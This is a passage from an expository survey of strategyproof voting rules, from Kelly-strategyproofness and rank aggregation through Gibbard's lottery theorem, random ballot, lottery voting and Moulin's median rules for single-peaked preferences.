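Plurality fails even Kelly's test. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) gives an example in which two voters rank a, b, c, two rank c, a, b, and one ranks b, c, a. Under plurality, a and c tie. If the last voter moves c to the top, c wins alone, and this voter prefers c to a. The Borda count and many other familiar rules fail on the same example.

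Some rules do pass Fishburn's test, including the one that returns every option somebody ranks first. The most attractive is the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside it by a majority. If one option beats every other by a majority, the top cycle contains only that option. Brandt and Lederer showed that, among rules that use only the margins of the pairwise votes, the top cycle is the only one that passes Fishburn's test, can return any set of options, and gives the same result when the whole electorate is duplicated. Its main defect is that it can include an option that every voter ranks below the same other option, though Brandt and Lederer expect this to be rare in large electorates.

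More rules pass Kelly's test. In *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, Brandt (2010) shows that a rule passes if its set of winners stays the same whenever voters move losing options down. The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set all have this property, and the last two choose more narrowly from within the top cycle.

These results require voters to have no ties in their rankings. That is a strong assumption, because a voter who cares mostly about the climate may find several parties equally unacceptable. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021) drop it in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*. They show that any rule that passes Kelly's test and lets every option win alone at some profile must sometimes elect an option that loses every pairwise vote. If the rule also depends only on how many voters prefer each option to each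 other one, and never returns an option when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, its winners must include at least one of each voter's favourites. In a large electorate, that can mean nearly every option on the ballot.

This escape also works only if ties are left unbroken. If a known, deterministic procedure then picks one of the winners, the rule and the tie-break together form a game form, and Gibbard's theorem applies to the combination.

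### Whole rankings

A university department may want to rank all its applicants because it does not know who will accept an offer. Defining manipulation here requires specifying when a voter prefers one group ranking to another. A common measure is the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. The ranking b, a, c is at distance 1 from a, b, c, and the ranking c, a, b is at distance 2.

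Bossert and Sprumont (2014), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, used a more cautious test. A rule passes if no voter can, by misreporting, produce a ranking that lies between the honest result and their own ranking, meaning one that agrees with the voter on every pair where the honest result did and on at least one more. Several kinds of rule pass, including the Kemeny rule, which returns the ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots.

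Athanasoglou (2016), in *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria*, argued that this test can be too weak and that a misreport should also count if it brings the result closer in Kemeny distance. Lederer (2026) gives an example of the difference in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*. Five voters submit abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb, and the Kemeny rule returns dabc, at a total distance of 13. If the fourth voter reports cbda instead of bcda, the result becomes cdab, which differs from the voter's true ranking on 3 pairs instead of 4. The voter gains the pairs c over d and c over a but loses b over c, so the new result does not lie between the honest result and the voter's true ranking.

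With three options, the Kemeny rule passes the distance test if ties are broken suitably. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, found the first rules that pass for any number of options and voters and are neither dictatorial nor constant. Under these rules, which they call semi-dictator rules, one voter has outsized influence, but committees of other voters can restrict it. The rules treat all options alike and rank x above y whenever every voter does.

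Giving every voter equal influence is harder. Lederer proved that no rule can do this while also respecting unanimous preferences and passing the distance test if there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. Suitable rules do exist for four options with two, three or five voters. A computer search found the contradiction behind the theorem. The shortest proof it yielded involves about 200 profiles, and the theorem has been checked with the proof assistant Isabelle.

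The distance test is open to doubt. Athanasoglou and colleagues discuss a professor who ranks three applicants ABC. The rankings BAC and ACB each differ from ABC on one pair, so under the distance test the professor should be indifferent between them. But if the department hires the highest-ranked applicant who is available, the professor has reason to prefer ACB, which keeps A on top. They also cite a 2018 result by Bonkoungou that, for rules that treat all options alike, dictatorship returns once voters may differ in how they compare rankings. Semi-dictator rules therefore depend on all voters measuring distance in the same way.

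### Linked yes-or-no judgments

Groups also vote on statements that depend on one another. Suppose a committee must grant tenure exactly when a candidate both teaches well and does good research. Member 1 accepts both claims, member 2 accepts only the teaching, and member 3 accepts only the research. Each claim has majority support, but members 2 and 3 form a majority against tenure.

If the committee votes on the two claims and draws the conclusion from them, the candidate gets tenure. Member 2 can prevent this by voting that the teaching is bad. Doing so helps member 2 if they care only about the tenure decision, but hurts them if they want the committee to reach the right view on each claim. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) found that this method is strategyproof only for members who care about the reasons. Voting directly on tenure is strategyproof for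 people who care about the outcome, but Dietrich and List note that it leaves the group's judgments incomplete, since the committee takes no view on teaching or research.

They also defined manipulation without mentioning preferences. A rule is manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group's verdict on some statement can change it to match their own view by misreporting. To avoid this, a rule must base its verdict on each statement only on the members' views of that statement, and must never let extra support turn a yes into a no. These conditions closely resemble the two Vickrey took from Arrow, and they lead to a similar result. When the logical links between the statements are rich enough, only a dictatorial rule meets both conditions and always gives the group complete and consistent judgments.

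### Candidates who enter or withdraw

Candidates can change a result even if every voter is honest. In a plurality election, a third-placed candidate who prefers the runner-up to the leader can withdraw, and supporters who share that preference will then vote honestly for the runner-up. This can change the result in the same way as in Pliny's debate, where the supporters of death voted for their second choice.

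In 2001 the economists Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton asked which rules give candidates no such incentive. They called a rule candidate stable if, when all the candidates stand, none can ever gain by withdrawing. They assumed that every candidate ranks themselves first but may rank the others in any order. A winner then never gains by withdrawing, so a rule is candidate stable exactly when a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner.

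Majority voting between pairs shows why this is difficult. Suppose three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, and a rule elects a when all three candidates stand but follows the majority when only two do. A majority prefers c to a, so if b withdraws, c wins, and b gains from this if b prefers c to a. Whichever candidate wins at first, one of the losers can change the winner in the same way.

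*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) recounts that Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton proved that, when no candidate is also a voter, only dictatorial rules are candidate stable and always elect an option that every voter ranks first. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) notes that non-dictatorial rules can meet both conditions when some candidates are also voters, as when a club elects one of its own members.

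The same 2026 paper describes a more favourable result for elections in which the candidates lie on a line and each voter, on either side of their favourite, prefers candidates closer to that favourite. Suppose the rule elects any candidate whom a majority ranks first, voters are honest, and no group of candidates can gain by jointly changing their decisions about whether to stand. Then the pairwise majority winner is elected.

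## Voting rules that use chance, from 1977

The theorems so far apply only to voting rules that don't use chance, so they don't cover random ballot, which draws one ballot and elects its first choice. Under this rule, each ballot either decides the result alone or has no effect, so nobody has a reason to lie. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) set out to find every rule with this property.

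### What counts as a gain

A lottery rule turns each profile into a lottery, which gives every option a probability of winning. A voter's ranking does not always determine which of two lotteries they prefer. Suppose a voter ranks a over b over c, an honest ballot gives each option a 1/3 chance, and a lie makes b certain to win. If the voter values a, b and c at 3, 2 and 0, the lie raises their expected utility (the average value, weighted by probability) from 5/3 to 2. If the values are 3, 1 and 0, the lie lowers it from 4/3 to 1.

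Gibbard considers a lie beneficial if it raises the voter's expected utility for at least one set of utilities that fits their true ranking. A strategyproof lottery rule must therefore make honesty the best choice however strong or weak a voter's preferences are. An equivalent test uses only the ranking. If a voter ranks a above b above c, no lie may raise the chance that a wins, or the chance that either a or b wins.

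### Three schemes and a theorem

Gibbard gives three examples of strategyproof lottery rules and calls all of them unattractive. One is random ballot. Another draws two options at random and uses the ballots to hold a majority vote between them, which is as safe from strategic voting as any majority vote on two options. The third tosses a coin to choose between the other two rules.

In the five-voter example, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Random ballot elects a with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5. If the rule instead draws a random pair of candidates and holds a majority vote between them, a wins two of the three possible votes and b wins the other, so their chances are 2/3 and 1/3. Tossing a fair coin to choose between these two methods averages the chances, giving 19/30 for a and 11/30 for b.

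Gibbard proved that, like these examples, every strategyproof lottery rule is a probability mixture of strategyproof rules, meaning that it picks one rule from a list with fixed probabilities and applies it. Every rule on the list either depends on only one voter's ballot or can elect only two options. Conversely, any such mixture is strategyproof, since voting honestly is best whichever rule is picked.

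A rule that uses only one voter's ballot need not elect that voter's favourite. For example, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) point out in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that it could toss a coin between the voter's top two options.

### Why every strategyproof rule splits up this way

In the proof, Gibbard considers a voter who swaps two neighbouring options on their ballot, raising y above x. He shows that a lottery rule is strategyproof exactly when no such swap changes the probability of any third option or lowers the probability of y.

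Under a strategy-proof rule, swapping two adjacent options x and y on a ballot cannot change the probability of any third option z. Suppose two ballots have the same group of options at the top, in any order, but the second gives the group a higher total probability. A voter whose honest ballot is the first, and who values everything in the group at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0, would gain by submitting the second. The group's total must therefore be the same on both ballots. This applies to the group of options ranked above z and to the group that also includes z, so z's probability, which is the difference between the two totals, stays the same after the swap. Any probability that y lost would then go to x, and a voter who truly prefers x to y would gain from the swap.

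Conversely, a voter can turn an honest ballot into any other ballot by a series of swaps, each raising a less preferred option above a more preferred one. If each swap can only move probability from the better option to the worse one, lying never helps.

For a given ballot, the amount of probability that moves when a voter swaps x and y depends on the other voters only through how each of them orders x and y. Suppose another voter swaps a different pair. At least one of x and y is missing from that pair, so the second voter's swap cannot change the probability of whichever is missing. The first voter's swap therefore moves the same amount whether or not the second voter has made theirs.

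Gibbard then shows that this amount is the sum of two parts. One depends only on the ballot of the voter who makes the swap, and the other depends only on how all the voters order x and y. The first parts combine into one rule for each voter, which ignores everyone else's ballot. The second parts combine into one rule for each pair of options, which can elect only options in that pair.

If a rule never uses chance, all the rules in its mixture must elect the same option at any given profile. The rule must then either depend on only one voter's ballot or choose between only two options, which gives a new proof of the 1973 theorem.

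### What happens when results must be efficient

Suppose we also require that an option never wins if every voter prefers the same other option to it. The economist Hugo Sonnenschein pointed out to Gibbard that, with at least three options, the only rules left are mixtures of dictatorships. The mixture cannot include a rule confined to x and y, because that rule would elect x or y even when everyone prefers a third option to both. A rule that depends on only one voter's ballot must elect that voter's favourite, because the other voters might all have the same ranking, and everyone would then prefer the favourite to any other option. If the mixture must also treat all voters alike, it must be random ballot.

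If the rule must also leave no other lottery that would give every voter a higher expected utility, only rules with a single dictator remain. For example, suppose one voter ranks the options x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x, and each values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their third at 0. Random ballot elects x or z with equal chances, so each voter expects 0.5, but both would get 0.9 if y won for certain. A similar example exists for any mixture that gives at least two voters a chance of dictating. The economist Richard Zeckhauser had reached a related conclusion in 1973, and Gibbard took parts of the argument from him.

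Gibbard's main theorem assumes that voters cannot report ties. If they can, a rule may let a "prime henchman" choose among the options that a dictator likes equally well. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, which is still dictatorial but is not a mixture of the kind Gibbard described. Any strategyproof rule that allows ties must be such a mixture whenever no voter reports a tie.

### The Borda count as a lottery

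The five-voter example gives 6 points to a, 7 to b and 2 to c under the Borda count. Suppose each option's chance of winning is proportional to its points, so a wins with probability 6/15, b with 7/15 and c with 2/15. One of a's three supporters now tells the earlier lie and reports a, c, b. The points become 6, 6 and 3. The chance that a wins stays the same, but a probability of 1/15 moves from b to c. This voter likes c least, so the lie that elected a under the ordinary Borda count now only makes the outcome worse for them.

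Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, shows why this works for any rule that gives fixed points for each place on a ballot. Drawing a voter at random and then electing an option with probability proportional to its points on that voter's ballot produces the same lottery. Here the ballot's first choice has a 2/3 chance and its second a 1/3 chance. A voter can do no better than to give higher chances to the options they like more.

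Lying can help a voter under the ordinary Borda count because a one-point change can transfer the whole victory from one option to another, whereas in the lottery one point always moves the same small amount of probability. The chances have to be proportional to the points themselves. If they were proportional to the squares of the first-place votes, for example, a voter whose favourite had one first-place vote against three each for two rivals could benefit from voting for one of the rivals instead. This would raise that rival's chance from 9/19 to 16/25, which the voter would prefer if they liked it nearly as much as their favourite.

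The drawback of the Borda lottery is that c has a 2 in 15 chance of winning even though all five voters prefer b to c.

### How close a lottery can come to familiar rules

Barberà (1979), in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework*, worked out which of the rules allowed by Gibbard's theorem treat all voters alike and all options alike. A rule that does both is strategyproof exactly when it mixes two kinds of lottery. The first kind draws a ballot at random and elects each option with a chance that depends on its rank on that ballot, where no rank gets a higher chance than the one above it. The second draws two options at random and elects one of them with a chance that never falls as more voters prefer it to the other. The Borda lottery belongs to both kinds, because one can also run it by drawing two options and electing the one that a random voter prefers.

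Barberà's result makes it possible to calculate how much strategyproofness limits a voting rule. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) showed that, with m options, a strategyproof rule can guarantee the pairwise majority winner a probability of at most 2/m, which Gibbard's random pair scheme achieves. That is 2/3 with three options but only 1/5 with ten, even if the same option would beat every rival by a wide margin.

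A strategy-proof rule can't always guarantee a win to the option that wins every pairwise vote. Suppose three voters rank the options acb, bca and cab. Option c beats both a and b by two votes to one. If the first voter reports abc instead, the three majorities form a cycle, and a may get some chance of winning. The first voter then gains if they value a highly enough. If a has no chance, the symmetry of the cycle can be used to find a voter in another profile with the same kind of opportunity.

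Brandt and colleagues also show that tolerating a few inefficient results doesn't help much. Suppose there are ten options, and a rule gives an option at most a 1% chance of winning when there is another option that everyone prefers. With at least 90% probability, the rule must then draw a voter and elect their favourite.

Procaccia measured how well a lottery can imitate a familiar rule. For each profile, he divided the average score of the option the lottery elects by the highest score, and he looked for the profile where this ratio is lowest. In the five-voter example, the Borda lottery elects an option with 89/15 points on average, which is 85% of b's 7. The table gives his results for large numbers of options. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats in pairwise votes, and maximin counts an option's supporters in its worst pairwise vote.

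| Rule to imitate | Best guarantee of a strategyproof lottery | Guarantee from picking any option at random |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | on the order of 1/√m | 1/m |
| Borda count | just above 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copeland's rule | just above 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Maximin | on the order of 1/m | 1/m |

For the Borda count, the hard cases are profiles in which one option is near the top of every ballot and the others take turns in the remaining places. That option has nearly twice as many points as any other, but a rule that uses only one ballot cannot distinguish it from the other options near the top, and a rule that draws two options will probably not draw it. Procaccia concluded that it was difficult to call his results a positive answer to the question in his title. But he thought the proportional lotteries were more reasonable than their guarantees suggest, since an option that loses every pairwise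 vote never wins under the random pair scheme, though it may win under a rule that ignores the ballots.

### Counting how much voters care

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen looked at the total value of the result to the voters, scaling each voter's values so that the favourite counts as 1 and the last choice as 0. Suppose there are ten options and nine equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite. Everyone values the tenth option at almost 1 and the other eight at almost 0. Electing the tenth option would give each voter almost 1. Random ballot never elects it, and gives each voter only about 1/9 on average.

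With m options, random ballot can guarantee only a share on the order of 1/m of the best possible total, which is no better than picking an option at random. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improved on this with a rule that picks an option at random three quarters of the time. Otherwise it draws a voter and picks at random from that voter's top √m options. It guarantees a share of about 0.37/m<sup>3/4</sup>. With 10,000 options, that is 0.00037 of the best total, compared with 0.0001 from picking an option at random. They also proved that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than a share on the order of 1/m<sup>2/3</sup>.

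Voters could instead report the values themselves. The computer scientists Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed a rule of this kind for three options, called the quadratic lottery. It picks a voter at random. If that voter reports a value r between 0 and 1 for their second choice, the rule elects their first, second and third choices with probabilities (4 − r²)/6, (1 + 2r)/6 and (1 − r)²/6. If the true value is v, the voter's expected utility is (4 − r² + v + 2vr)/6, which is highest at r = v. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mixed this lottery with random ballot and obtained a guarantee above 0.660 for three options and many voters. No strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than 0.641.

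The quadratic lottery never gives anyone's favourite a chance above 2/3, even if all the voters agree on it. In 1980 the Norwegian economist Aanund Hylland proved that a strategyproof rule can make use of reported values only if it doesn't guarantee that a unanimous favourite wins. The only strategyproof rules with that guarantee are those that draw a voter and elect their favourite. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, had extended his own theorem to any kind of ballot, but only where each person has finitely many strategies, which excludes ballots that accept any number between 0 and 1. In 2013 Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen still described finding all the strategyproof rules for such ballots as an open problem.

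### Options as points in a space

Random ballot does much better if voters and options are points in a space, such as places in a city or positions on policy, and each voter wants the winner to be as close as possible. The rule uses only the voters' rankings, and we compare the average distance from voters to its choice with the average distance to the best option.

Suppose nine voters live at a, and a tenth lives halfway between a and b and votes for b. If a and b are 1 apart, the voters' total distance from the winner is 0.5 if a wins and 9.5 if b wins. Random ballot elects b one time in ten, so the expected total is 1.4, or 2.8 times the minimum. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) proves that with n voters this ratio never exceeds 3 − 2/n, so the example is the worst case for ten voters.

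No rule without chance can guarantee a ratio below 3, even if voters are honest. Random ballot therefore matches the best worst-case guarantee of any such rule, while asking voters only for their first choices. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) shows that random ballot usually does better than its worst case. For large electorates with randomly drawn rankings, the highest ratio compatible with the ballots averages about 2.

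Lottery rules that voters can manipulate have lower worst-case ratios. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, found one with a ratio of 2.1441, with proofs that an AI model produced under his guidance. It chooses a lottery so that a random voter is unlikely to prefer any one option to the best of several draws from the lottery. No rule based on rankings can get below about 2.1126. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) reports that the limit for strategyproof lotteries is 3, so requiring strategyproofness in this setting raises the worst-case ratio from about 2.14 to 3.

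### When voters can report ties

If voters have several favourites, random ballot needs a way to choose among them. Random serial dictatorship puts the voters in a random order, and each in turn keeps only the options they like best among those left. It is strategyproof, but it can produce a lottery when another lottery would be better for every voter. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. Braces mark options that a voter likes equally.

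| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a, c}, {b, d} |
| 2 | {b, d}, {a, c} |
| 3 | {a, d}, b, c |
| 4 | {b, c}, a, d |

Random serial dictatorship gives a and b a chance of 7/24 each, and c and d a chance of 5/24 each. A coin toss between a and b would be just as good for voters 1 and 2, who get one of their favourites half the time either way. Voters 3 and 4 would also still get a favourite half the time, but they would no longer risk their last choice, so the coin toss is better for them whatever values they attach to the options.

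Brandl and colleagues proved that no rule can avoid this kind of waste if there are at least four voters and four options, the rule treats voters alike and options alike, and nobody can gain by lying. The theorem is strong because it counts a lie as a gain only if the lie benefits the voter under every set of values that fits their ranking. When nobody reports ties, random ballot meets all these conditions and avoids the waste. The proof came from a program that searches for contradictions among logical and numerical constraints. It found 94 constraints on 47 profiles that cannot all hold, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified the result.

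### Protecting only some voters

Under Gibbard's definition, a rule fails if a lie could benefit even a voter with very unusual values. Relaxing this definition allows rules that rely less on chance. In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) use the same weak definition as Brandl and colleagues but exclude ties in voters' rankings. One rule that then qualifies elects the pairwise majority winner if there is one and otherwise picks an option at random. Another makes each option's chance proportional to a high power of its first-place votes, which can come arbitrarily close to plurality. A voter may well gain by lying under these rules, but not for every set of values that fits their ranking.

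Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, instead asks which voters never gain by voting dishonestly under a given rule. One of his rules elects an option if all but at most k of the n voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random ballot. Suppose x is one vote short of that threshold. A voter who likes x second best can guarantee that x wins by ranking it first. The voter loses a 1/n chance of getting their favourite but avoids up to a k/n chance of getting their last choice. Honesty is therefore always best if the gap in value between the voter's first and second choices is at least k times the gap between the second and the last.

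With k = 1 that is a strong preference, and with k = 10 it is an extreme one. Lederer also proves that any rule that protects voters who are almost indifferent between their top two options, and never elects an option when everyone prefers another, can hardly guarantee an option a higher chance than its share of first places. He argues that one can sometimes ignore such voters, because people seldom value very different options almost equally. But elections often include two similar candidates, and their supporters have the strongest reason to vote tactically.

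Chance also adds little to rules that return a set of winners. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) studies rules that draw a set of options at random. If a unanimous favourite must win alone and voters may have any beliefs about how the final winner will be chosen from the set, the only strategyproof rules again draw one voter and return their favourite. If voters treat all members of a set as equally likely to win, a rule may also draw two voters and return both their favourites.

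### Lottery voting

Gibbard thought random ballot leaves too much to chance, and he called all the mixtures in his theorem "grossly defective" ways to make community decisions. If 99 of 100 people want one policy and the other person wants a different one, random ballot has a 1% chance of adopting the policy that only one person wants. When a community makes a single important decision, there are no later draws to make up for a bad one.

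The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar defended the same method for a different purpose. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984), he proposed as a thought experiment that each district elect its legislator by drawing one ballot at random. A candidate with 60% of the vote would have a 60% chance of winning the seat. Amar meant this only for choosing representatives, who would then decide issues in the usual way.

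Amar's argument concerned minorities, not strategic voting. A group with a fifth of the vote in every district can lose every seat under plurality, and then has little influence on any law. He thought the two usual remedies were inadequate because judges who protect minorities have to decide for themselves which groups deserve protection, and integration can destroy a group's distinct culture. Lottery voting would help any group with votes, including political minorities such as libertarians and socialists, without anyone having to choose which groups to protect. He compared the change to the history of American juries. Officials once picked jurors for their moderation and good sense, which left out many poor people, women and people who were not white. Many courts later began drawing names by lot to get a cross-section of the community.

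Amar (1995), in *Lottery Voting*, accepts that single districts could produce odd results but expects them to average out across a legislature. In a legislature of 100 seats, a party with 20% of the vote in every district would win 20 seats on average, and usually between 12 and 28. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses similar averaging to apply random ballot to AI systems.

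Lottery voting would also remove the usual reason to abandon a small party, since every vote for it adds to its chance of a seat. But a voter who cares mainly about which parties control the legislature, rather than who wins their district, might still vote for a moderate party's candidate instead of their favourite party's if they expect that seat to decide who governs.

Averaging over many seats answers the objection about chance, but it does not help compromise candidates. Suppose the voters in every district split evenly among three parties, and all of them rank their district's independent candidate second. The independent would beat each party's candidate two to one, but lottery voting would never elect the independent because no ballot ranks that candidate first.

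## Options on a line and the median rule, from 1980

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options, which is unrealistic for some decisions. When a committee sets a budget on a scale from 0 to 100, few members who like 60 best would prefer 20 to 50. If rankings of that kind never occur, the group can use a rule that is strategyproof, treats all voters alike and does not rely on chance.

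### Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black studied single-peaked preferences in 1948. When options lie along a line, a voter's ranking is single-peaked if the voter has one favourite point, the peak, and likes options less and less as they get further from it in either direction. The voter may rank options on opposite sides of the peak either way, so someone whose peak is 60 may prefer 90 to 50 or 50 to 90. Weymark (2011) recounts in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that Black thought many real choices fit this description. Examples are how much of a public good to provide and which candidate to choose on a left-right spectrum.

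The rankings of a group are single-peaked only if they all fit the same line. With three options in the order a, b, c, every ranking fits except acb and cab, which put the middle option last. So a group's rankings of three options fit some line exactly when there is an option that nobody ranks last. The rankings abc, bca and cab, which produce a majority cycle, fit no line because each option comes last once. The proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem uses these three rankings in its fourth profile, so the proof does not work for single-peaked preferences.

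### The mean and the median

Suppose five committee members want to spend 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The mean is 42. If the member who wants 90 reports 100, the mean rises to 44, which this member prefers. The member who wants 10 can report 0 and bring it back to 42. If everyone exaggerates as far as the scale allows, three members report 0, two report 100, and the mean is 40. No member can then gain by changing their report, even though none of the reports matches what the member wants.

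The median, or middle value, is 30, and it stays at 30 when the last member reports 100. A member whose peak is above 30 changes nothing by reporting any other number from 30 upwards, and can only lower the median by reporting a number below 30. If the member who wants 60 reports 0, for example, the median falls to 20. Similarly, members who want less than 30 can only raise the median, and the member who wants 30 already has their favourite. A voter can therefore move the median only away from their own peak.

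A coalition also can't change the median without making at least one of its own members worse off. To raise the median from 30 to some higher number y, at least three members must report y or more. Only two members have peaks above 30, so the coalition must include someone with a peak of 30 or less, who prefers 30 to y. The same reasoning applies to lowering the median.

The median also beats every other amount in a pairwise majority vote. The members who want 10, 20 and 30 prefer 30 to any higher amount, and those who want 30, 60 and 90 prefer it to any lower amount. With an even number of voters there may be two middle peaks, and Black assumed that one voter could choose between them.

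### Moulin's theorem

The French economist Hervé Moulin found all the other rules with this protection in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). Suppose a rule is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, treats all n voters alike and is efficient, meaning that it never picks an option if there is another that everyone prefers. Moulin showed that any such rule adds n − 1 fixed points to the voters' peaks and takes the median of all 2n − 1 numbers. Conversely, every choice of fixed points gives a rule that meets the conditions.

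Later writers call the fixed points "phantom voters" because they act like ballots that never change. A rule for five voters needs four of them. The table shows some possibilities for peaks of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90.

| Fixed points | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | picks the median peak |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | picks the lowest peak |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | 60 | picks the second-highest peak |
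| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | keeps 50 unless all peaks lie on the same side of it |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | moves up by 20 for each voter at 100 when the others are at 0 |

The rule in the fourth row suits a group that wants to keep an existing budget unless everyone wants to move it in the same direction. The rule in the last row gives 40, the same result the mean gave after all five members exaggerated, but here the members can get it by reporting their real peaks.

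Like the plain median, these rules are strategyproof because a voter's report has to pass the middle number to change the result. It is harder to see why there are no others, but the case of two voters contains the main idea. We follow Moulin in assuming that the rule depends only on the voters' peaks.

Let b be the result when one voter reports 0 and the other reports 100. The rule treats the voters alike, so b is the same whichever voter reports 0. Suppose voter 2 reports 100. Voter 1 can then get 100 by also reporting 100, since the rule is efficient, and can get b by reporting 0. Voter 1 cannot get anything below b, because if they could, they would gain by lying when their peak is 0. Voter 1 must also be able to get every point between b and 100. If there were a gap, a voter with a peak inside it might prefer either edge, and a rule that uses only the peak would sometimes pick the wrong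 one. So voter 1 gets the point between b and 100 that is nearest to their peak. If voter 2 reports 0 instead, voter 1 gets the nearest point between 0 and b.

Suppose voter 1's report stays at x while voter 2's report varies. By the previous step, voter 2 gets the larger of x and b by reporting 100 and the smaller by reporting 0. The earlier reasoning then shows that voter 2 gets the point between x and b that is nearest to their peak. That point is the median of x, b and voter 2's peak, so the rule is a median with one fixed point, b.

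With more voters, the fixed points are likewise the results the rule gives when one voter reports 100 and the rest report 0, when two report 100 and the rest report 0, and so on. Choosing them means deciding the result when every voter is at one extreme or the other.

Weymark shows that any efficient, strategyproof rule depends only on voters' peaks, so this need not be assumed. If the rule need not be efficient but its possible results leave no gaps, it has n + 1 fixed points, and the result always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. For example, with five voters and all six fixed points at 50, the result is 50 whatever the voters report.

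A rule that need not treat voters alike assigns a number to every possible group of voters, which makes 32 numbers for five voters. A group's number is the lowest result its members can guarantee by acting together. In a dictatorship, every group containing the dictator can push the result all the way down, and no other group can lower it at all.

Like the plain median, all these rules also resist manipulation by coalitions. Barberà and colleagues point out that this extra protection disappears when voters decide several dimensions at once.

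### How much depends on the line

A single voter whose preferences are not single-peaked can make the median rule manipulable. Suppose three people choose between low, medium and high spending on state schools. One has a peak at low and another at medium. The third is a parent who likes high spending best but would otherwise use a private school, and so prefers low spending to medium. If everyone reports their favourite, the median is medium, but the parent can make low win by reporting low.

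This example generalizes. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, consider the rule that picks the lowest peak and the rule that picks the highest, and assume that every option is the favourite in at least one ranking a voter could hold. Both rules are strategyproof only if all the rankings that voters can hold are single-peaked on that line. To see why, suppose a voter likes t best and prefers a to b, although b lies between t and a, and everyone else likes b best. The rule that picks the peak nearest to a's end of the line elects b. If the voter reports a as their favourite, the rule elects a, which the voter prefers.

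Bhattacharya and Pramanik prove this for trees, which are networks with exactly one route between any two points. A line is the simplest kind of tree. Preferences are single-peaked on a tree if the options get worse along every route leading away from the favourite.

The result concerns particular rules, and other rules may tolerate a wider range of preferences. Shurojit Chatterji and Jordi Massó (2018) and Chatterji and Huaxia Zeng (2023) studied this question using looser versions of single-peakedness. According to Lederer's *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025), they showed that strategyproof rules without a dictator exist for such preferences and that, under suitable side conditions, any domain that allows such rules must have this looser structure.

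Similar results hold for lottery rules that, unlike random ballot, can elect a compromise that nobody ranks first. In 2016 Chatterji, Arunava Sen and Zeng studied such rules that use only voters' first choices and always elect a unanimous favourite. Bhattacharya and Pramanik report the study's finding that a domain allows a strategyproof rule of this kind exactly when the domain is single-peaked on a tree.

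Restrictions other than single-peakedness can also be useful. Saporiti (2007), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, studied preferences under which one can line up the voters instead of the options. Suppose people vote on tax rates, and for any two rates, voters below some income prefer the higher one and voters above it prefer the lower one. This income may differ between pairs of rates. Such preferences need not be single-peaked, but Saporiti found that median rules are strategyproof for them if all the fixed points are at the two ends of the scale. The group can then pick the median peak or, say, the second-lowest, but it cannot favour a compromise value such as 50.

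### Majority rule without cycles

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, studied majority rule without assuming that the options lie on a line. They showed that, in an electorate so large that ties are negligible, electing the pairwise majority winner is strategyproof, even against coalitions, whenever voters cannot hold three rankings that form a cycle such as abc, bca and cab. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition. So do preferences under which, among any three candidates, one is so divisive that voters rank that candidate first or last, but never second. They suggest that Donald Trump was such a candidate in 2016.

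To prove this, suppose x wins when everyone votes honestly, and a coalition tries to elect y instead. Everyone in the coalition must prefer y to x, so the majority who prefer x to y are all outside it and still rank x above y on their ballots. Therefore y cannot beat x.

They also showed that a rule must be majority rule if, on some domain, it is strategyproof and efficient, treats all voters and all options alike, and nearly always gives a single winner who would still win if losing candidates dropped out. Suppose instead that, with two options, y beats x with only 40% support. Since the rule treats options alike, x must also win when x has 40% and y has 60%. A third of y's supporters can then pretend to prefer x, which gives x 60% and y 40%, so y wins and they gain by lying. Moulin's theorem allows more rules because it does not require equal treatment of the options. Picking the lowest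 peak, for example, favours one end of the line.

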